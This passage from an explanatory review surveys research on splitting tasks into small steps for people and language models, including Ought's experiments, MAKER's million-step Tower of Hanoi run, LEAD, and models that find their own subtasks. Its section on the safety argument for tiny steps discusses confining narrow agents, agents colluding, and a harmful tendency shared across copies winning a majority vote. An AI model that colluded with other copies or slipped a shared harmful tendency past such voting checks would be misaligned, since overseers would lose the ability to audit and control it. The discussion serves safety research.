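The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Under a more lenient rule that Ought used to study errors, nine false claims passed. In eight of them, judges missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotes, which can't show that evidence is missing.

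Another false claim was that a film's characters were high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of the characters was a college graduate, but no short quote made this clear. Such a quote on its own can make a claim seem more than 60% likely, while the whole review makes it less than 10% likely. Sometimes 300 characters, rather than the 200 that Ought allowed, would have been enough to correct the impression. In other cases the necessary context was scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters.

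The same rule rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of these, and in six the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, one reviewer spent a paragraph describing the everyday cruelties a character suffers. Anyone reading it can tell that the reviewer likes the film, but the reviewer doesn't state this in any single sentence.

Ought's employees wrote these claims and knew the purpose of the experiment. They had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 arguments, so claims from other sources might well be harder to judge.

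### Choosing where to split

All these experiments measured whether people could do small steps, but not whether small steps reduced search. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa, Ho and colleagues studied how people choose subgoals and proposed that they choose ones that reduce the computation needed for planning.

Suppose you want to walk from work to the post office and aren't sure of the way. You do know the way to a café, and it is easy to plan a route from there. Going by the café may make the walk longer, but it saves planning. Correa and colleagues give each plan a score:

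score = −(length of the route) − (time spent planning it)

When a subgoal splits a journey in two, the journey's score is the sum of the scores for the two parts. The best subgoals give the highest average score over all the journeys someone might have to make in that place.

If three new paths lead on from every junction and the post office is 10 junctions away, a planner who considers every route of that length has to look at 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If the café is 6 junctions from work and 6 from the post office, a planner who goes through the café considers 3⁶ routes for each part, or 1,458 in total. If considering a route takes as long as walking one junction, the direct plan scores −59,059 and the detour scores −1,470, even though the detour is two junctions longer.

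This small example illustrates the argument for factored cognition, because two shallow searches replace one deep one. The second search uses only one fact from the first, that it ended at the café.

But someone has to know about the café to use it as a subgoal. Correa and colleagues note that finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task itself. In their model, the effort can still be worthwhile because the same subgoals serve many journeys, but this benefit doesn't apply to a problem that comes up only once.

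The benefit also depends on how the planner searches. A subgoal at the midpoint helps a planner who explores systematically but hinders one who wanders at random, because the wanderer might have found the post office without passing the café and now has to find both.

To test the model, Correa and colleagues had 806 people each learn their way around one of 30 networks of eight places. The places appeared in a circle in random order, so their positions gave no clue to the route. While moving, people saw only the connections from their current place. After 60 practice journeys, people said which places they would use as subgoals on 10 further journeys.

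The model predicted these choices better than two earlier theories, which explain subgoals by the structure of the network or by how briefly the best routes can be described. In its most successful version, the planner looks one step ahead, then starts again and looks two steps ahead, and so on. A rule of thumb that favours places on many of the shortest routes between other places, like the only bridge in a town, predicted the choices even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like this rule to approximate the best subgoals, although calculating it exactly would also take a lot of work.

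People who chose subgoals more often took somewhat shorter routes, but Correa and colleagues found no sign that they finished their journeys faster. The subgoals people chose were also only loosely related to the routes they took. When a journey had several equally short routes, the one people had taken fitted the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes. The experiment supports the idea that people choose subgoals that would reduce search, but it didn't measure the reduction because it couldn't count the routes people considered in their heads.

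Each participant also learned the whole network and made every journey alone, so nobody had to divide a task for a stranger or work on half a journey without knowing where it led.

### From people to machines

Many of the problems Ought's volunteers had would matter less for machines. A language model can read ten pages of notes in seconds, and a developer can run thousands of copies of it at once. A tree that occupied 22 people for two months might take a model a few minutes. A developer can also train a model on one kind of step for far longer than any volunteer would practise it. So a group of people running out of time is only weak evidence that machines would fail. The trees Christiano had in mind for amplification are far larger than anything Ought could have staffed, so factored cognition could work for machines even if no group of people ever demonstrated it on a very hard problem.

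Limits on information do carry over. If the quotes a judge sees don't reveal that the activists are adults, a faster judge who sees only those quotes can't know it either. A model will probably do better if a developer shows it the whole review instead of 200 characters, but then the step is no longer small, which undercuts much of the original argument for splitting the task.

Ought gave each step to several judges because different people make different mistakes. A vote among copies of one model would help less, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

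Ought also wanted to use experiments like these to collect training data. It said that the only concrete way it knew to train machines to deliberate was to record people taking small, explicit steps in narrow contexts. The film experiment produced 2,722 judgments, each with a written explanation. But the average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even those whose claims were false. A model that learned to imitate the average judge would be just as credulous.

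None of the experiments tested whether small steps keep a solver from searching. The volunteers were adults who brought a lifetime of planning experience to each 90-second question. Researchers could record what the volunteers wrote but not how they arrived at it. With a trained model, researchers can at least try to examine the internal computations.

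## Experiments with language models that are given the plan

A language model can carry out far more small steps than Ought's volunteers had time for, but every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. To study this problem separately from how to divide a task well, researchers give a model the whole plan and measure how long the model can follow it.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is then pᵗ. If p is 99%, that chance is 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

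Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this around to ask how long a task a model can finish. If q is the chance of success you want, the number of steps is

H = ln(q) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, this gives 69 steps when p is 99%, 693 when it is 99.9% and 6,931 when it is 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% is barely noticeable on a test of single steps, but it allows a task ten times as long. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a model could make only about one error per 1.5 million steps.

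Sinha and colleagues tested this with a very simple job. Each model got a dictionary that gave every word in a list a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. (It had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning.)

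The error rate also rose as the task went on, partly because the conversation got longer and partly because it already contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including large ones. Deleting the earlier turns helped, as did using versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer, which stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. Small contexts therefore have a practical benefit besides safety, since a solver that can't see earlier mistakes can't imitate them.

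Reasoning also lets a model do many steps in one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered without reasoning first managed six at most.

The formula pᵗ describes such long replies poorly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy typically stayed close to 100% up to some length and then fell. They attribute this pattern to small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier text, which build up until they are large enough to change the output. If so, errors are less likely in the first few steps of a reply than a constant error rate would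 suggest, and more likely in the later ones.

Later models have the same weakness at greater lengths. In *Staying on Task* (2026), the best of several open models, from DeepSeek, fell from 91% accuracy on tasks of about 4,000 tokens to 55% on tasks of about 128,000. At the longest length, it still got 96% on arithmetic steps but only 26% on steps that rearranged tables. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) put several separate problems into one call and found that accuracy dropped by much more than the error rates on the single problems would predict. As the number of problems grew, the models wrote less reasoning for each one without being told to.

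### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went to the other extreme and gave each model call a single step. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰−1 = 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Leading reasoning models, when asked for all the moves at once, had usually succeeded with five or six discs but almost never with more. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar collapse in newer models once the solution is too long for them to keep track of the position.

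Each call in MAKER gets the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The model replies with the next move and the position after it, and a program copies these into the prompt for the next call. The strategy is to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't move it.

With two discs on the first peg, the small disc goes to the second peg, the large disc goes to the third, and the small disc then moves onto the large one. The same two rules work for any even number of discs. Following them requires no thought about future positions, although planning a solution from scratch takes some foresight. Little information has to pass between steps, because 20 numbers in three lists describe the position after any number of moves.

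MAKER protects each step from errors in two ways. It sends the same prompt several times and accepts the first answer to lead every other answer by k votes. It also discards suspect replies (those that are too long or in the wrong format) before counting votes, and asks again.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose a step can get only two answers, the right one with probability p and a single wrong one with probability 1−p. This is the worst case for voting because all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

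Let k be 3. One way for the right answer to win is to get the first vote, lose the second and then get three in a row, which has probability p⁴(1−p). If we swap every vote, the wrong answer wins instead, with probability p(1−p)⁴. The first sequence is (p/(1−p))³ times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, and the ratio is always the same because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For any k, the odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1−p))^k to 1, which makes its probability

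1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

If the task has s steps and each call does m of them, there are s/m subtasks. All of them have to succeed, so the probability of finishing without an error is

(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

For the 20-disc puzzle with one move per call and p = 0.99, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | Odds that the right answer wins a step | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
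|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% |
| 4 | 96 million to 1 | 99% |

With k = 3, voting picks a wrong answer about once in 970,000 steps. The puzzle has slightly more steps than that, so we should expect about one wrong move per run, and about a third of runs should have none. Raising k to 4 makes a wrong decision 99 times rarer.

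The right answer usually gains the required lead, k, quickly, so a step needs only about k/(2p−1) votes on average. With k = 4, that is 4.1 votes per step, or 4.3 million calls for the whole puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long would need k = 6 for the same 99% chance of success.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved that this logarithm is unavoidable for some tasks. They studied chains in which a wrong step can't be detected at later steps. If the system can only repeat each step and compare the answers, finishing n steps reliably takes on the order of n log n calls. A perfect checker for each step removes the logarithm, because the system can retry the step until the checker accepts an answer.

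### Why long calls are expensive

Giving each call more steps doesn't lower the success rate in this formula. With m steps per call, a fully correct reply has probability pᵐ, and the most likely wrong reply, which has one particular mistake, has probability pᵐ⁻¹(1−p). The ratio between them is still p/(1−p), and there are fewer votes to win.

Longer replies require more samples because two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they agree on every move. A reply of m steps matches either the right answer or its main rival with probability pᵐ + pᵐ⁻¹(1−p) = pᵐ⁻¹. The remaining replies contain other combinations of mistakes and are wasted. The system therefore needs 1/pᵐ⁻¹ times as many samples as it would with one step per call, and this factor grows exponentially with m. At p = 0.99, it is 1.09 for ten steps per call, 2.7 for 100 and about 23,000 for 1,000, so asking for the whole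 puzzle in every reply would be infeasible.

These numbers strongly support short calls, but they are weak evidence for limiting each call to one move. Ten moves per call would need only 9% more samples for each move, and the formula omits the prompt, which MAKER had to send again for every vote on every move. If accuracy stays near 100% for the first part of a reply, as Raju and Netrapalli found, the increase would be even smaller. MAKER might have cost less with a few moves per call.

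### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models got a randomly chosen move wrong. Small models without special training in reasoning did about as well as some more advanced ones, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of discs grew. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest mistakes among the commercial models, but the researchers expected gpt-4.1-mini to cost far less in total, so they used it for the full run. Its error rate on replies of ordinary length was around one in a thousand, so k = 3 was enough.

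The system decided most moves within three or four votes and got every one right. A simpler rule, accepting the first answer to get three votes, would also have worked.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. The prompt listed the discs on the third peg from bottom to top, starting with 14 and ending with 2. Some replies mistook disc 14 for the top disc and moved disc 13 onto the peg, which is illegal because disc 2 was on top. Some of these replies wrote the 13 at the beginning of the list and others at the end, so their votes were split between two different wrong answers. When Meyerson and colleagues continued sampling afterwards, the right answer's lead kept growing. But independent errors at a rate of one in a thousand would almost never make 18 votes necessary, so the model was much less reliable than usual on this position.

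Discarding suspect replies helped with such cases. About one in ten replies longer than 700 tokens was wrong. In one of them, the model treated disc 2 as free to move although disc 1 lay on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the strategy allows only one, and repeated itself until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues lowered the limit to 750 and rejected badly formatted replies instead of repairing them. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced only one or two such moves, but there were many more with the lenient settings.

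The format check looked for missing brackets and also rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 discs exactly once, so a reply that lost a disc wasn't counted in the vote. The check therefore partly tested the answer itself, and the programmers could write it because they knew the puzzle.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi. They chose it to test whether a language model can execute a plan reliably, and put the strategy in the prompt so that planning failures wouldn't interfere. (Models that aren't given a strategy suggest this one most often.) The result shows that a chain of a million small steps can succeed, which was far from obvious because a 1% error rate per step ruins most chains of a hundred steps. It doesn't show that a model can find such a chain for an unsolved problem.

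### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one on every step. Where it isn't, additional votes make failure more likely. Suppose a model gets one step right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. The right answer then wins the vote only 23% of the time with k = 3, and less than 2% of the time with k = 10.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Players have to swap n red checkers on the left with n blue ones on the right, starting with one empty cell between them. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n+1)²−1 moves, which is 3 for one checker of each colour and 195 for 13. Again the prompt contained a complete strategy, and each call made one move.

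In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 discs. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 of each colour. A system that could have made a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi therefore got stuck in fewer than 200 moves of Checkers Jumping. Later calls couldn't correct an earlier mistake because they were given only the new position.

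For the hard moves, the models usually chose correctly but wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. On two of its worst moves, o4-mini dropped a checker from a long row of reds, which left the board too short. GPT-5.2 added an extra blue checker. Different models also failed on largely different moves, which suggests that the difficulty came more from the models than from the puzzle.

LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) prompts the model for the next move several times. If all the replies agree, it accepts the move. Otherwise, it prompts for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any continuation that contradicts the move already made. Each remaining continuation counts as a vote for its move at the current step, and LEAD accepts the first move to lead by three votes.

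Each entry in the table is the percentage of 50 runs that solved the whole puzzle. Both methods in the table use a lead of three votes.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | One move per call, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 96 | 100 |
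| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 80 |

Without voting, single moves did much worse, and GPT-5.2 solved at most 36% of the puzzles at any of these sizes. With voting, it solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15 and nearly all with 16, presumably because the puzzle with 15 happened to contain a position that it usually got wrong. LEAD wasn't always better, though. The reasoning version of Qwen3 solved every puzzle of size 14 with single moves and voting, but only 84% with LEAD.

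LEAD also uses many more tokens than voting on single moves. For 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with voting. With GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers, LEAD used 43.5 million tokens, about 21 times as many.

Adding voters has limited benefit if they share the same weaknesses. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when voters have common causes of error, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the probability that those causes push the voters' accuracy below one half as the number of voters grows. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured correlations between open models from different developers. It calculated that if each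 voter is right 80% of the time, the error rate with an unlimited number of voters would still be between 21% and 90% of a single voter's. Mixing models could still make a chain of steps succeed if different models struggle with different steps, as they did in Checkers Jumping.

### The finest division was not the best

In Checkers Jumping, calls that made one move each did worse than calls that were given a little more of the task. GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when Pushkin and Abbé let it choose how many moves to make in each call, then restarted it from the new position. For most other models and puzzle sizes, this method did worse than single moves, so very long calls generally hurt performance too.

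LEAD also brings back some of the search that small steps were meant to avoid. When a move is disputed, the system generates many possible continuations, each eight moves deep, and compares them before choosing. The comparison happens outside the model, where people can read it. But the model also has to work out a longer stretch of the solution in each reply, so a developer who wanted steps too simple to need any planning loses some of that simplicity.

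It is less clear that foresight caused the improvement. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that a model may notice an early mistake when it leads to a contradiction later. But their data for GPT-5.2's worst move with 15 checkers of each colour suggest that arriving at the difficult position from an easier one helped instead. When the continuation began at that move, GPT-5.2 got it right half the time, and its accuracy was still 50% at the end of the eight moves, so looking ahead apparently didn't expose the error. It got the same move right 74% of the time when the continuation began one move earlier, and every time when the continuation began two moves earlier.

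A simpler remedy might also have worked. A program that counted the checkers would have rejected the boards with one too few or one too many, just as MAKER's format check rejected positions with missing discs. Pushkin and Abbé used MAKER's voting in their comparison but not its rejection of suspect replies, and they say it is unclear how many systematic errors such rejection would catch. Their results show that voting on single moves can fail, but not that lookahead is necessary to fix it.

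A more ordinary task provides weaker evidence for an intermediate division. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had agents decide how value-added tax applied to 40 invented sales, mostly cross-border. Each case had the same five subtasks, such as classifying the goods and finding the right tax rate, but Santos varied how many of them each agent handled. One agent doing all five under an orchestrator, a program that hands out the work, got 72% of the answers right, while five agents with one subtask each got 77%. Both intermediate arrangements got 83%. The broad agent tended to go wrong early, when deciding which country's rules applied, while the narrow agents most often failed at the last step, which combines all the earlier decisions. However, the intermediate arrangements' advantage over the finest division didn't reach the threshold Santos had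 set beforehand, and 40 cases are too few to be conclusive.

Recent models still make more mistakes when a task is divided very coarsely. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of mathematics problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Solving a whole chain in one call needed much less input than going step by step, but produced fewer correct results. How finely to divide a task therefore depends on how much trouble an error would cause as well as on what the model can do. If a wrong answer is easy to spot and retry, one large call may be the better choice.

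### The safety argument for tiny steps

Meyerson and colleagues argue that systems like MAKER would be safer than ever-larger single models. An agent with one narrow job needs to know little about the world and can do little to affect it, so it is easier to confine and audit. Running several agents separately on each step gives them less opportunity to collude. If small models can do most of the work, developers can avoid some of the dangers of more powerful ones. They add that small models with limited tasks may also be less likely to become sentient and suffer without anyone intending it.

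The first point is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi. A model that sees three lists of numbers learns nothing it could use against anybody, and a program can check its move. This protection weakens as the steps need more context. A model that judges whether a paper's evidence is sound has to read the paper, and there may be no program that can check its judgment.

Separate calls to a model can produce the same mistake. MAKER used the same model for every vote, and on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, a majority of copies gave the same wrong board. A harmful tendency that all the copies share could win a vote in the same way.

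Narrow agents may also be bad at noticing errors in what they receive. Santos inserted a false but correctly formatted record into the tax system. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, but it fell most in those with the narrowest agents, even though they had handled delays and broken tools well. An agent that sees only the previous agent's conclusion has little to check it against.

The case for small models is stronger when the work only requires following rules. For a million moves, gpt-4.1-mini was enough because the prompt already contained the plan. The hard moves in Checkers Jumping required reasoning models, longer replies and many more tokens, even though the prompt also contained the strategy.

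### Where the steps come from

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs someone to supply steps so small that a model is likely to produce a correct answer and no wrong answer is more likely. They say the central question is whether, for some important problems, such a division doesn't exist or would take too much computation to find. They also distinguish execution from insight, the creative work of coming up with ideas and plans, and say that insights may involve uncertainty that splitting can't remove.

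They are somewhat hopeful because every computation a language model performs already divides into simple operations on a chip. There may be a level between those operations and the whole problem where the pieces are still small but people can describe them in words. Such a level may exist, but operations on a chip, like the single comparisons in the chess tree, don't explain an answer, so they are poor evidence for it.

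Voting also requires the system to recognise when two answers to a step are the same. MAKER requires an exact match, which is easy for a move such as "disc 2 from the third peg to the second", but two sound paragraphs about the risks of a tram line would almost never match. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for business tasks, therefore recommends choosing subtasks partly so that a program can compare several agents' answers. Choosing subtasks this way could favour questions with short answers over the questions people most need to ask.

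In a small pilot, Meyerson and colleagues let the system decide how to divide the task of multiplying two large numbers, which language models often get wrong when they answer directly. One kind of agent proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the results. Because good proposals can differ, a second kind of agent voted for one from a list of candidates. The system split each part again in the same way, up to a fixed depth. Other agents then solved the smallest problems, and further votes chose among the possible combined answers.

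With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, the system got all its five-digit multiplications right once it used enough votes, and 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication is a favorable test for this method because textbooks describe several ways to split it and each part has a single correct answer.

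## Experiments with language models that must find the subtasks themselves

A model that can carry out every step of a plan may still be unable to write the plan. Several research groups have compared models that are given the subtasks with models that have to find them.

### A plan from someone else

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately. They took 38 problems that the small model Qwen3-8B had failed to solve from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote a list of intermediate goals for each problem. Qwen3-8B then got eight more attempts at every problem, with different kinds of help.

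With no help, the model solved 2 of the 38 problems at least once. It solved 5 with a general instruction to break the problem into steps, and also 5 with a list of goals from a different problem. With the right goals, it solved 17. Adding the correct answer to each goal didn't raise the number further (it solved 15), so on these problems the model could do the steps but mostly lacked the right way to divide them.

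A list of goals reveals part of the solution. Someone who reads "find the radius of the inner circle" learns that the inner circle is useful. As with the maze and Euclid's proof, much of the insight is in choosing the subquestions. The researchers had also switched off Qwen3-8B's extended reasoning, which may have made it worse at finding its own goals.

Having the right goals seems to have mattered more than how finely the list divided the work. Wang and colleagues had the stronger model write lists about four times as fine for 33 problems from a larger set, and the outcome was the same as before on 85% of them.

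### What GPT-3 could do with a division

The early experiments used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which was bad at arithmetic. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave it nested arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The prompt contained ten worked examples that simplified an expression one operation at a time, so the researchers had chosen the subtasks. GPT-3 also received the whole expression in a single call. On the simplest problems it got 66% right this way, compared with 15% when it had to answer directly. With three levels of nesting it got 17% right, compared with 1.6%.

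Writing out steps also gives a model more computation before it answers. To control for this, EleutherAI added spaces to the direct prompts until they were as long as the worked solutions. With this padding, accuracy on the simplest sums was 14%, so the extra length alone didn't help.

The method failed on MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer choices each. GPT-3 never did much better than the 20% expected from guessing, even with worked solutions in the prompt. EleutherAI suggested that those solutions left out the hard parts, such as noticing that distance is speed multiplied by time.

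In least-to-most prompting (2022), the model itself divides the problem into subtasks. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a method that lists all the subtasks first, then solves them in order, making a separate call for each and feeding each answer into the next call.

Even a good list of subtasks doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. A model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author. In 2022 Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap, defined as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers every subquestion correctly. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that they found a gap of around 40%. The gap shrank when the model wrote out its reasoning, and shrank further when it asked and answered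 its own follow-up questions.

### Developers who repair the division

Reppert and colleagues at Ought kept people in charge of dividing the task into steps. A developer would write a simple division, run it on papers for which the correct answers were known, find the step that had failed, split or repair that step, and repeat the process.

One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The first version picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from that. It was right about whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 papers, and described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20. The final version reached 98% and 65%. Accuracy also rose on two other tasks, from 53% to 70% on how well participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers on language processing.

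The developers had modelled part of the placebo program on their own reasoning. This part listed the groups in the trial, described each one and checked whether any looked like a placebo group, but it contributed almost nothing to the 98%. Nearly all the improvement came from asking the same question about every paragraph separately and combining the answers, which also takes many more model calls. Reppert and colleagues didn't test whether a simpler method would have done as well with the same amount of computation. A list of keywords such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94%, although it described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

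The steps that made most sense to the developers were not the ones that helped, which is some evidence against the idea that a good division should follow the way people think. Asking about each paragraph is still easy to check, and each call requires very little text as input.

### Newer models divide routine problems unprompted

By 2024 models no longer needed worked examples for school mathematics. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the word problems in GSM8K. It got 33% right when it had to answer immediately, and 93% when the prompt added only "Let's think step by step." The model split each problem into steps and carried them all out in a single call.

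The compositionality gap hasn't gone away, though. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found it in newer models that had to go straight from an input to the final result, for example from a book to its author's year of birth. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested questions that combine a step of common sense with a step of arithmetic. On average, models solved both steps separately 80% of the time but the whole question only 51% of the time. So for at least 29% of the questions, they could solve both steps but got the final answer wrong, which is a gap of at least 36% by Press and colleagues' definition. The gap was just as large in models trained to reason.

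Wang and colleagues looked for a stricter kind of failure, in which a model can reach each goal separately but still can't solve the problem when given all the goals and their answers. Six models failed this way on 33% to 48% of 354 problems, or 24% to 37% excluding apparent grading errors. These shares are high partly because Wang and colleagues had selected problems that one of the models could solve in pieces but not as a whole.

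Some of the failures were also easier to fix than they looked. Wang and colleagues took 18 that seemed genuine and gave Qwen3-8B all the intermediate answers. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts, and five of the 18 turned out to have faulty reference answers. But combining answers is a subtask too, and it can be the hardest one. On one problem, Qwen3-8B reached both goals in all eight attempts, yet failed every time after receiving both answers. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved that problem six times out of eight with the same help.

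### One call or several

If a model already divides a problem within one call, separate calls are worthwhile only when they improve the results enough to justify the extra tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared one call that reasons step by step with three methods that use several calls. The first chooses each subtask after seeing the result of the previous one, the second writes a complete plan and follows it in order, and the third writes a plan that shows which subtasks depend on which. GPT-4o-mini chose the subtasks in every case. The table gives each method's score in percent, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

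| Task | One call | One subtask at a time | Plan in a line | Plan with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.17 (396) | 91.66 (2,700) | 92.34 (2,443) | 90.67 (1,943) |
| Competition mathematics | 50.73 (890) | 44.83 (5,866) | 52.09 (10,521) | 48.06 (4,330) |
| Short programs | 86.26 (725) | 90.07 (3,422) | 83.21 (7,887) | 83.97 (3,857) |
| Story with ten trivia answers | 51.20 (816) | 63.00 (4,966) | 54.20 (18,784) | 64.10 (6,596) |
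| Questions about several texts | 63.00 (1,467) | 53.52 (5,181) | 63.22 (8,255) | 65.52 (6,600) |

On school mathematics, separate calls used five to seven times as many tokens and did slightly worse. They helped most with the stories, where the model has to write one text that includes the answers to ten unrelated trivia questions. The score is the share of correct answers that appear in the text.

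Liu, Liu and colleagues didn't give the single call the same number of tokens, which it could have used for several attempts and a vote, so some of the gains may come from extra computation. But extra computation can't explain all of them, because on the stories the sequential plan used nearly three times as many tokens as the plan with dependencies and scored ten points lower. Trivia questions don't depend on one another, so putting them in sequence only makes each call read more.

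In all of these methods, every call received the original question as well as earlier results. On competition mathematics, using a larger model to carry out the plan improved accuracy much more than using a larger model to write it. This could mean that dividing a problem is easier than carrying out the steps. But because the solvers could see the whole question, they may also have ignored bad plans, which a solver with only one piece of the task could not do.

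Their own system picks a method for each question, has a model rate its confidence in the answer, and tries another method if the rating is low. About 85% of its final answers came from methods that use a single call. On the short programs it scored 88.55% with 846 tokens, close to the best method's score with a quarter as many tokens. Without the confidence check it scored 85.98%, no better than one ordinary call, so the benefit on these programs came from checking and trying again.

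### Taking the subgoals away

Trying again could also explain why systems with explicit subgoals do well. *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) tested this with ExeDec, a system for finding a program from a few examples of its inputs and outputs. ExeDec uses two small networks trained for the purpose. One predicts what the data should look like after the next step, which becomes the subgoal. The other takes the current data and the subgoal and writes a single function meant to turn the first into the second. ExeDec runs the function and repeats the process.

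Zenkner and colleagues removed the subgoal network and gave the function writer the final output as its target every time. They called the function writer once for each subtask ExeDec had created, so both versions had the same number of tries at writing a function.

In one task, the program had to turn [42, −48] into [42, 42]. A single function that replaces each number with the largest so far is enough. ExeDec's subgoal network predicted [−48, 42] instead, so the system sorted the list. In the next step it compared the sorted list with the original and kept the larger number in each position, which gives [42, 42]. This step made up for the bad subgoal, and the resulting program fits all the examples, which contain two numbers each. But it isn't the intended program, because it turns [3, 1, 2] into [3, 2, 3] when the right answer is [3, 3, 3].

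On lists, the version without subgoals did only slightly worse than ExeDec, except on programs longer than any in the training data, where it did poorly. ExeDec was also better at combining kinds of function that had never appeared together in training. On the other list tests, the subgoals made little difference and sometimes did harm, so Zenkner and colleagues attribute most of the success to calling the function writer repeatedly. ExeDec's predicted subgoals were much closer to the intended ones when the task was to edit text, where the pieces of a program are largely independent, but the researchers didn't test ExeDec without subgoals on text.

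### Choosing where to cut

*DISC* (Light, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets a program decide where to divide a solution after the model has written it. The program samples several complete solutions and scores them. It then keeps the first 15% of the best one and samples new endings. If the new endings look more promising than the old ones, it keeps that beginning permanently and continues from there. Otherwise it tries a beginning 15% as long. For a solution of 400 tokens, it would first try keeping 60 tokens and, if that failed, 9.

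To judge how promising a set of endings is, DISC calculates

z = (best score − average score) / standard deviation

and prefers the lower value. If the scores follow a bell curve, the next sample has a 16% chance of beating the best one so far when z is 1, but only a 2% chance when z is 2. DISC therefore puts more samples where another try is likely to pay off.

With ten samples per problem, GPT-4o-mini's failure rate fell from 50% to 47.5% on 200 programming problems, from 15% to 14% on 500 mathematics problems, and from 57% to 51% on 108 newer programming problems. The first figure in each pair is for the best of three simpler methods, which cut at every token, at every line or not at all. The gains are about five problems on each of the first two sets and six or seven on the last.

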